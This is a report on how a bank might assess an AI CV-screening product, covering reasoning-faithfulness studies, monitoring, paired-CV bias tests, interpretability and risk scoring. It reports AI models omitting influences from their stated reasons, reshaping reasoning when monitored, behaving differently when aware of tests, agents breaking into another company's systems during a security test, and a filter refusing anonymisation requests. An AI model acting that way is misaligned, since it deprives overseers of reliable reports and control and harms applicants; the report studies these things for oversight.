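Researchers usually don't know what influenced a model's answer, so some of them plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

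*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

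These results are much higher than those from 2025, but the test had also changed. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and measured 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the hosting service may have updated the model.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the method of judging. For the hints about a professor, one automated method classed 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful and another classed 53.9%. The stricter method checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other mostly searched for phrases that mentioned it. If a vendor claims that its model's explanations are 90% faithful, the bank should ask how the vendor measured faithfulness.

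Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, using a rough keyword search. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that sees only the final text could therefore miss an influence that the model had recorded in its reasoning. Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress these acknowledgements goes further than the evidence, because the prompt asked the models to choose an answer and didn't ask them to list what had influenced them.

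The hint experiments have other limits. A planted hint is much more conspicuous than most details in a CV, and a multiple-choice question has one right answer, whereas a hiring decision rarely has one. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some of the changes in answer may have been random. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in a model's ordinary answers instead of planting hints. For example, a model might give the same answer to two logically opposite questions and use a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test, but their reasoning was still not always faithful.

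### Explanations as a guide to behaviour

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether an employee was likely to leave. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original decision. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

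NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of their errors, so the NSG is 25%.

Every model's explanations helped, with NSGs between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations of the same decisions by other, sometimes stronger, models. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that outside observers lack, and that their stated reasons are not pure invention.

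However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. The rate was about 7% for the most advanced models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody has measured the rate for CV screening, but at 7%, about 840 of the bank's 12,000 applicants a year would get a seriously misleading reason.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

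That example involves gender, but changing a sensitive detail did not generally make misleading explanations more common. When the models predicted someone's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the person's education changed, and no more likely when sex, race or age did. The models seem to have had trouble describing the factors that mattered most to the task. The bank should therefore check what the product's reasons leave out about qualifications and experience, as well as gender and ethnicity.

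### Whether newer models are more faithful

The evidence on the faithfulness of the newest models' reasoning is mixed. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic's internal tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some situations. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically. Nobody can say whether faithfulness has improved overall, because no company publishes a full set of tests and the companies use different methods.

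The evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor is clearer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning text, and said the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This evidence comes from the institute's own tests of unreleased models, so it does not depend on what developers choose to publish.

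A model might also be able to deliberately reshape its reasoning when it knows that someone is monitoring it. Davies and Bearman report that this ability was substantially greater in GPT-6 Astra than in OpenAI's earlier models and slightly greater in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. A model that can disguise its reasoning will not necessarily do so, but its reasoning is less reassuring when it looks innocent.

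### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

A monitor can act when a model's reasoning mentions a plan to break the rules, though the absence of such a mention proves little. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can help detect bad behaviour if it correlates with that behaviour, even if it doesn't perfectly reflect the model's internal calculation. In another experiment Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor that looks for serious misconduct may therefore do better than the overall figures suggest.

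Reasoning text is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. This is often true of agents, which work through long tasks and can take actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught this if it had been switched on. That is the company's judgement of its own safeguard, but it is plausible given how much planning the agents wrote down.

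Developers can accidentally destroy the value of a model's written reasoning as evidence. If they penalise a model for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing about them without changing what it does. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how many more problems a monitor catches when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. A small difference would mean that the reasoning adds little.

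Scoring a CV is a short task that a capable model could probably do without written reasoning, so the bank should expect to learn less from monitoring that reasoning than a company that uses agents would. The vendor could still search the reasoning for crude errors, such as signs that the model had misread a date, used the wrong job advert or found hidden instructions in a CV. The bank should ask whether the vendor receives the full reasoning or a summary, and how long the vendor keeps it.

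### Changing one detail of a CV

The bank can test the product's stated reasons with the same paired CVs it uses to look for bias, and it needs only black-box access. It submits two copies of a CV that differ only in the name, then compares the reasons as well as the scores.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for hiring, loans and university admissions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other, and its stated reason was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

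The researchers used a language model to suggest which details might matter, then tested each one on seven models. They reported a hidden bias if a detail had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Even a statement that the detail was not a factor counted as citing it. In hiring, the hidden biases were between about 3 and 5 percentage points, and favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black people. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, a bias a bank might not have thought to check for. About a third of the biases detected across all three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so some of them may be due to chance.

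The bank can interpret its own results as follows, provided the differences persist when it repeats the test.

| Score | Stated reason | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The name affects the score, and the reason leaves this out |
| Changes | Changes, but does not mention the name or what it suggests | The name affects the score, and the model justifies the two scores with different facts or judgements |
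| Changes | Mentions the name or what it suggests | The name affects the score, and the reason is at least partly faithful |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | There is no sign that this name matters for this CV |
| Stays the same | Changes | The reason is unreliable even though the score is stable |

If the score changes but the stated reason doesn't, the reason may still be true, because the applicant's limited management experience may have lowered both scores. But the reason is incomplete, and the bank should not give it to an applicant as the full explanation. The test also doesn't show what the model inferred from the name, which could suggest ethnicity, gender, age or social class. Using several names for each group makes it less likely that one unusual name caused the change.

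### Why one pair of results is not enough

A model can give a different score and a different reason when it processes the same CV twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness must allow for this variation and that a single run is not definitive evidence.

Suppose that a CV scores 68 with one name and 62 with another, and that repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 4 points. (These figures are invented.) The difference between two single scores has a standard error of

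√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. If the bank runs each version ten times and the averages still differ by 6 points, the standard error is

√(4²/10 + 4²/10) ≈ 1.8 points.

The gap is now more than three standard errors, which is good evidence that the name affects the score for this CV. The bank should also compare all 20 reasons, because a single reason that mentions the name might be as unrepresentative as a single score.

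Repeated runs help explain one applicant's result. To estimate the average gap between groups, the bank will usually learn more by running the same number of queries on different CVs. Measuring small gaps requires a very large sample. Gao and colleagues used more than 24,000 pairs of applications per model to measure gaps of a few percentage points or less. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or had no gap, so the bank should look for a difference in either direction.

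The bank should run this test without altering the product's usual prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate, so adding a request for a reason might change the scores the bank is trying to explain.

A vendor that learns of a gap may offer to tell the model to ignore gender, or to remove names from CVs, but neither is certain to work. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested both fixes with 43,200 queries, using 60 Japanese CVs and five models. The instruction made no meaningful difference to the bias. Using software to remove personal details triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and 42% of requests were refused. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from CVs without names if the CVs mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black university. The bank should therefore repeat the test after any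 fix, using CVs that contain clues to gender and ethnicity other than names.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by studying its internal calculations instead of the text it writes. When a model processes a CV, millions of small units called neurons each produce a number. Researchers use several methods to try to work out what these numbers represent.

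A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that represents a concept, such as a job title or a nationality. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes a circuit as a group of features that work together to carry out part of a calculation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a concept from the model's activity. For example, a probe could detect whether the model has inferred that an applicant is a woman.

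A probe can show that the model has this information, but not that it uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's activity and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They recorded a model's average activity on text about each of two demographic groups, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that represented race or gender. They then neutralised that difference by moving the model's activity to the midpoint between the groups. Bias fell, which is good evidence that the model's representation of race or gender had contributed to its decisions. The change lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma-3 models.

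### The debate about neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers long believed. Researchers thought that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts, so they trained separate tools to pick out the individual concepts in a model's activity. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

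A follow-up by Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the argument. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a second model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, which is an easier test than distinguishing between closely related passages.

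In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promoted the word "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron is hard to interpret from the subjects that activate it alone, because they seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple.

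Even if every neuron in a model had a clear label, a complete explanation of why one applicant scored 45 might be far too long for anyone to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest.

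The research already has some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open-weight models. This worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. These were experiments, and none involved explaining decisions about job applicants.

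Developers also use internal analysis to assess their own new models. For example, Anthropic found evidence inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had affected some of its choices. A deployer could not have discovered this from the model's outputs alone and has to rely on Anthropic's account.

### What a deployer can use

The bank's options depend mainly on whether the vendor's product contains a closed or an open-weight model.

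| Evidence | Closed model | Open weights | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason shown by the product | Available | Available | May describe known weaknesses |
| Changed-attribute test | Possible if the contract permits testing | Possible | May give results for other tasks |
| Full reasoning text | Often replaced by a summary | Available if the model writes it and the vendor keeps it | May give results on faithfulness and monitoring |
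| Features, probes, neurons and circuits | Not available to an ordinary customer | Possible with specialist skills and hardware | May give selected findings |

Some outsiders get more access to closed models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has seen the full reasoning of several developers' internal models under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman recommend similar access for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators, but a bank buying recruitment software would probably not qualify.

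If the vendor used an open-weight model instead, it could save the full reasoning and hire a specialist to look for representations of race or gender inside the model. The bank could also commission this analysis itself, using a copy of the same weights and the vendor's prompt. The bank would still need to run its paired CVs through the finished product, because the analysis would cover only the model.

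## Turning missing information into a risk score

Even if the hypothetical bank thoroughly reads the vendor's documents, tests the product and checks its explanations, it will still lack some of the facts on its list. It must then decide how those gaps should affect the product's risk score. In the worked example below, the same evidence gives a score of 2.15 or 3.95 out of 5, depending on what the bank assumes about two unknown facts. The bank would do better to report the whole range and then investigate the gap most likely to change its decision.

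### How organisations score AI risk

Many organisations rate each harm's likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5. They then multiply the two ratings or look them up in a coloured grid known as a risk matrix. A harm with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 scores 8 out of 25 when multiplied.

Some risk scores are a weighted sum of a product's ratings on several factors, such as data protection and accuracy. This suits a product that could cause several kinds of harm, but a good rating on one factor can offset a bad rating on another.

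Organisations often use the risk score to put each system in a tier, such as low, medium or high risk. The tier usually determines how much testing a system needs and who must approve it, so a high-risk system is not necessarily rejected.

### Where opacity enters

An assessor can treat opacity as a risk factor and give a model a worse rating because people can't see how it works. This method is simple, but it treats not knowing about a harm as if that were itself a harm.

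An assessor can also account for missing information by giving less credit for controls. For example, a bank might refuse to count a bias test that it cannot confirm. This method works only when the missing information is about a control.

The remaining option is to report a separate confidence rating alongside the score, such as "3, low confidence". In GRADE, a method for reviewing medical research, reviewers estimate the size of a treatment's effect and separately rate how certain they are of it. Dalerci and colleagues likewise scored language models for transparency separately from their energy use and knowledge of German politics. No model did best on all three, which a single combined score would have hidden. However, a busy manager may read the 3 and ignore the confidence rating.

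### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors mostly treat opacity as a risk factor. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) has applied since May 2024 to UK banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each bank assigns its models to tiers based on ratings of their materiality, meaning their size and importance to the business, and their complexity.

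The regulator expects more risk from models that are hard to explain in non-technical terms or whose outputs are hard to anticipate. For newer technologies, a bank may consider a model's interpretability, explainability and transparency when rating its complexity. The model's tier should also reflect the extra uncertainty if its data do not represent the bank's customers, or if the bank has done little to compare it with alternatives. The changes in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) did not affect these rules.

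A higher tier brings more rigorous validation and more frequent monitoring. This is difficult with closed models, because the bank has to examine them most closely despite having little information about them. Under SS1/23, vendors' products should meet the same validation standards as the bank's own models. If validation finds serious deficiencies, the bank should consider strict controls on the model or a ban on particular uses.

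SS1/23's definition of a model is so broad that it would probably cover the CV-screening product if the hypothetical bank were British and in scope. But materiality depends largely on the bank's own business and finances, so the product could fall in a low tier even if it treated applicants unfairly. The bank therefore needs a separate score for harm to applicants.

Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, OSFI, has similar rules in its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which take effect in May 2027. A model's rating depends on its inherent risk, including its complexity, its autonomy and the reliability of its inputs. Institutions can organise these factors in their own way. One suggested scheme is "uncertainty and impact", which would separate what the institution doesn't know from how much harm the model could do. A new model can have a temporary rating until someone has reviewed it, which would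 suit a product with open questions.

OSFI wants institutions to know the residual risk as well, but does not expect them to base oversight on it. This is sensible, since a bank that relied on residual risk could reduce its scrutiny of a model because of controls that might not work.

Singapore's central bank has also proposed counting opacity towards an AI system's risk. Its draft guidelines, open for consultation until January 2026 according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, would have financial firms assess each AI system for impact, complexity and reliance. *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the compliance consultancy Waystone, includes the model's opacity under complexity.

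ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, objected to using complexity as a main driver of the rating. It argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what the consequences could be. Its members would benefit from lower ratings, but their objection is reasonable. A complex model that drafts job adverts can do less harm than a simple scorecard that rejects applicants. Opacity mainly makes mistakes harder to predict and notice, so a bank should first ask how much damage a mistake could do.

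### Canada's published scoring method

Supervisors let banks choose their own formulas, but the Canadian government publishes the one its departments use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire for automated decision systems. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as for peer review and human involvement.

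Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, account for only 15 of the 169 risk points. Questions about data account for 55 and questions about impact for 52.

Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should "select the lowest score option". For a risk question, this is normally the most favourable answer, so not knowing about a danger does not raise the department's risk score. For a question about safeguards, the lowest score gives no credit, as if the safeguard were absent.

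Losing credit for safeguards near the 80% threshold can raise a system's level. A system with a risk score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. The 15% deduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. A department that could not confirm safeguards worth 16 of the 77 points would fall below the threshold and lose the whole deduction.

Under the wording in GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a government department can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data are representative or contain biases, but must explain why. This records the gap, but it affects the risk score only if "Unsure" adds more points than the favourable answer.

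A completed assessment shows how much a few points can matter. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that predicts which recalculations of unemployment benefits would change nothing, so that the department can close them. The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, where decisions need no direct human involvement.

The department answered that the algorithm was neither secret nor difficult to explain. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, those two questions were worth at most 6 of 126 points. If the same scale applied here, the system's 30 points were 24% of the maximum, and six more would have raised its score to 29% and moved it to Level II.

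### Counting the same gap twice

In the part about safeguards, the same department answered that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. This is compatible with its other answer, since an analyst might be able to explain a model that doesn't generate reasons itself. But if nobody could explain a department's model, that single shortcoming might both add risk points and prevent the department from earning safeguard points.

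Double counting can change a decision. Suppose that the bank has given a product a score of 3.0 and will approve anything up to 3.5, but then discovers that it cannot confirm the vendor's bias test. (All the figures here are invented.) One assessor adds an opacity factor with a weight of 0.2 and a rating of 5, and scales down the other factors to make room:

0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4

A colleague prefers to add 10% to the score because of low confidence, which gives 3.3. The product passes with either adjustment alone. With both, the score is 3.74 and the product fails, even though the bank is missing only one fact.

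To check whether it has counted a missing fact twice, the bank can ask which entries in its assessment would change if it learned that fact. If two entries would change and both concern the same harm, it has probably double counted. Two entries may be justified when the fact is relevant to two different harms. For example, not knowing the model's version makes it harder both to rely on earlier bias tests and to tell a rejected applicant how the decision was made.

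Opacity can also be harmful in itself. An applicant who can't get proper reasons for a rejection is worse off even if the score was correct. The bank can rate that harm separately from the risk that the product is biased.

### The bank's score

The bank rates the CV-screening product on five factors from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The bank has no reliable figures on whether the product makes more errors for some groups than others, and the developer has not described the training data. All the ratings and weights are invented.

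| Factor | Weight | Rating | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Reasons for applicants | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Version control | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Group error | 0.30 | Unknown | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Training data | 0.15 | Unknown | 0.15 to 0.75 |

The known factors contribute 1.70 to the score, and the unknown factors have a combined weight of 0.45. The bank approves products that score 3.5 or less, so its decision depends on the rule it uses to score the unknown factors.

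| Rule for unknowns | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.70 / 0.55 | 3.09 | Approve |
| Assume the midpoint, 3 | 1.70 + 0.45 × 3 | 3.05 | Approve |
| Assume the worst, 5 | 1.70 + 0.45 × 5 | 3.95 | Reject |
| Assume the best, 1 | 1.70 + 0.45 × 1 | 2.15 | Approve |

Leaving unknown factors out of a risk score has the same effect as assuming that they are as good as the average of the known factors. It also gives the vendor a reason to withhold any fact that would rate worse than that average.

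The bank should report the score as a range, from 2.15 to 3.95. Because the approval limit falls inside this range, the bank does not yet know enough to decide, and no rule for scoring missing information will change that. It should find out which missing fact would help most in making the decision.

A group error rating of 1, 2 or 3 would guarantee approval whatever the training data are like, while a training-data rating would guarantee it only at 1 or 2. Group error is therefore the more useful rating to find out. It is also the easier one, because the bank can run its own test, whereas only the developer can describe the training data.

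Suppose a local test puts group error at 2. The score is then 2.30 plus whatever the training data contribute, so the range is 2.45 to 3.05. The whole range is below 3.5, so the bank can approve the product. It should still record what it does not know about the training data, although this no longer affects the decision.

Test results are uncertain as well, so the bank should decide in advance which results correspond to which rating. If the confidence interval from its test covers ratings of both 2 and 3, it should calculate the risk score using each. The range would then be 2.45 to 3.35, and the bank could still approve.

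### Using probabilities instead of extremes

The range does not show how likely the extremes are. The bank would exceed its limit only if group error were 5 and training data at least 3, or if group error were 4 and training data 5. These are four of the 25 possible combinations, so if all 25 were equally likely, the chance that the true score exceeded the limit would be 16%.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approving a product with a true score above the limit would cost the bank €500,000 on average, and rejecting one within the limit would cost €50,000. The expected cost is 0.16 × €500,000 = €80,000 for approving the product and 0.84 × €50,000 = €42,000 for rejecting it. The bank should reject the product, even though its average score across all the combinations is 3.05.

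The same method shows how much a missing fact is worth. If the bank tests for group error first, there is a 60% chance of a rating of 3 or less, and it can then approve the product safely. With a rating of 4 or 5, it would still be cheaper to reject, at an expected cost of €40,000 or €20,000 respectively. The overall expected cost falls from €42,000 to

0.2 × €40,000 + 0.2 × €20,000 = €12,000.

The test is therefore worth up to €30,000. The same calculation for the training data gives €20,000, so the bank should again start with group error unless the test costs much more.

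These calculations require probabilities, and the bank has little basis for choosing any, including equal odds. Suppose the bank's experts thought there was only a 10% chance of a group error rating of 4 and a 5% chance of a 5, and kept equal odds for the training data. The chance of exceeding the limit would fall to 5%, and approving the product would be cheaper than rejecting it, but it would be hard to show whether the experts were right.

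To do better, the bank would need results from comparable products, or estimates from people whose past predictions it has checked. Published bias tests help only a little because models differ so much, even within one company. The bank would also need to know whether the gaps are related. If poor training data caused the group errors, and both ratings were therefore always the same, the chance of exceeding the limit would be 20% instead of 16%. A large organisation that tests dozens of products could gradually collect this evidence. A bank assessing its first such product would probably be more honest to report the range.

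### Whether silence is bad news

The main argument for assuming the worst comes from economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of bad quality.

Suppose that each vendor knows its own group error rating, that ratings from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) are equally common, and that vendors can reveal their rating or stay silent but can't lie. If nobody revealed anything, buyers would assume the average, 3, so vendors with a 1 or a 2 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent vendors would have an average of 4, so those with a 3 would disclose too. That would leave only ratings of 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so vendors with a 4 would also disclose. Only vendors with a 5 would have no reason to disclose, so a buyer should assume that a silent vendor has a 5.

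The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: the vendor has the information, buyers know that it does, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers can trust what the vendor discloses. The first is often false for AI vendors, because many have never measured errors by group and the model's developer may not share its own results with them.

Later economists, including Ronald Dye in 1985, studied what happens when some sellers have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the vendors have never tested their products, and that their true ratings average 3. Tested vendors with a 4 or a 5 can now hide among them. The average rating of all the silent vendors is

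(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.7 ≈ 3.4.

A vendor with a score of 3 would still disclose it, because 3 is better than 3.4, but a vendor with a 4 would stay silent. Silence still suggests a high risk, but a much lower one than a 5. The bank can learn more from silence by asking whether the vendor has tested for group errors. A vendor that says it has results but refuses to share them deserves a worse score than one that has none.

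People also seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing, and the other player then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate.

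Players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, as the theory predicts. But when players said nothing, their partners guessed too high on average. Partners became more sceptical only after repeated feedback on what the hidden numbers had been. A bank rarely gets such feedback, because it seldom learns what a vendor withheld. Professional buyers may be warier than laboratory players, but the experiment is a good reason to write down a rule for scoring missing information instead of leaving it to each assessor's instinct.

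### The case for and against assuming the worst

A worst-case rule encourages vendors to disclose moderate faults, while the usual alternatives discourage disclosure. Suppose the vendor has tested its product and knows its group error rating is 4. The table shows the bank's score if the vendor stays silent and if it discloses the rating, with the training data unknown in both cases.

| Rule for unknowns | Score if the vendor stays silent | Score if it discloses the 4 |
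|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.09 | 3.41 |
| Assume the midpoint | 3.05 | 3.35 |
| Assume the worst | 3.95 | 3.65 |

Disclosure improves the vendor's score only under the worst-case rule. Even then, the score of 3.65 is above the limit, so disclosure alone would not win the contract.

The rule gives a vendor no reason to disclose a very serious fault, since it gets a 5 either way. It can even penalise a vendor for disclosing one. If a vendor volunteers that its product misreads CVs with two columns, an assessor may add this fault to that vendor's score sheet but not to its competitors', even though their products may have the same fault. The bank should use the same list of factors for every vendor and recognise that a known fault is often easier to manage than an unknown one. For instance, it could send every two-column CV to a recruiter.

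Small vendors have a stronger complaint, because a company with ten employees may have a good product but no staff to produce the evidence a large competitor can supply. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) note in *AI Transparency Atlas* that comprehensive documentation is expensive and requires dedicated teams. A bank that rejects every model with missing information could therefore end up buying from the largest vendors in the mistaken belief that this manages its risk.

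Large vendors also have more people to write polished documents. If a detailed but untested claim is enough to lower a score from 5 to 2, a vendor can get a better score just by writing well. The bank can limit this by giving credit only for claims with adequate evidence, using the same grades it used for the vendor's documents.

The rule also rejects many acceptable products. In the bank's example, 21 of the 25 possible combinations are within the limit, but a worst-case score would exclude them all. If the bank knows little about any of the products, it will have no way to choose between them, because they will all score close to 5.

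These objections are convincing if the worst-case score is final, but much weaker if the vendor or the bank can improve it with evidence. The bank could offer to run the group error test itself, which would cost a small vendor little and give a large one no advantage for writing well. Keeping the worst-case rating makes sense when the factor is important, the evidence would be affordable and the vendor refuses to help. A score of 5 serves little purpose for a minor factor that nobody could reasonably establish.

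### Why a documentation score is not a risk score

A busy assessor might use somebody else's transparency rating instead of scoring each gap. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov and colleagues, December 2025), for example, rates how fully a model's public documents cover each topic. An automated system searches for the documents, and three language models classify each topic by majority vote as covered in detail, merely mentioned or left out. Safety evaluations account for 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, for 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

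The score measures how completely a company has documented its model. A developer that reported in detail that its model underrates women's CVs would get full marks for fairness testing, and a bank that chose the higher score would buy that model over a perfectly fair one that got no marks because its developer had published no test.

The weights may not suit the buyer either. Fairness and bias evaluations make up 3% of the Atlas score, the same as excluded uses and less than the 5% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The bank's own scheme gives group error a weight of 30%. The Atlas weights are reasonable for judging the most capable general-purpose models, but they don't reflect a recruiter's concerns.

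The same company can also get very different scores from two documentation measures. Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI was among the large developers scoring about 80%, but it scored 14 out of 100 in that month's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers topics such as training data and how people use the models in more detail. Neither score shows whether xAI's models are risky.

The Atlas is also imprecise about smaller companies. The paper's summary puts most providers below 60%, a chart shows smaller ones between 40% and 65%, and the conclusion puts many of them below 50%. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might write their documents to raise their scores, and argue that this is harder when the judges require methods and results as well as headings. That should discourage empty statements, but a language model can't verify a document's results by reading it.

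A documentation score can still help a bank predict how much work an assessment will take, because a vendor whose model scores badly will probably leave more gaps for the bank to fill.

### What any risk number leaves out

Even a risk score based on complete information would be crude. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox used mathematical analysis to study risk matrices, which are grids that combine likelihood and impact. He found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

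Suppose a bank divides likelihood into five bands of 20 percentage points and losses into five bands of €200,000, then multiplies the two band numbers to get a risk score.

| | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 21% (band 2) | €410,000 (band 3) | 6 | About €86,000 |
| Product B | 19% (band 1) | €990,000 (band 5) | 5 | About €188,000 |

Product A has the higher matrix score but less than half the expected loss. Cox showed that when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that the worst harms are the rarest, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks probably follow this pattern. For example, a recruitment product might often misread a date but only rarely exclude a whole group of applicants.

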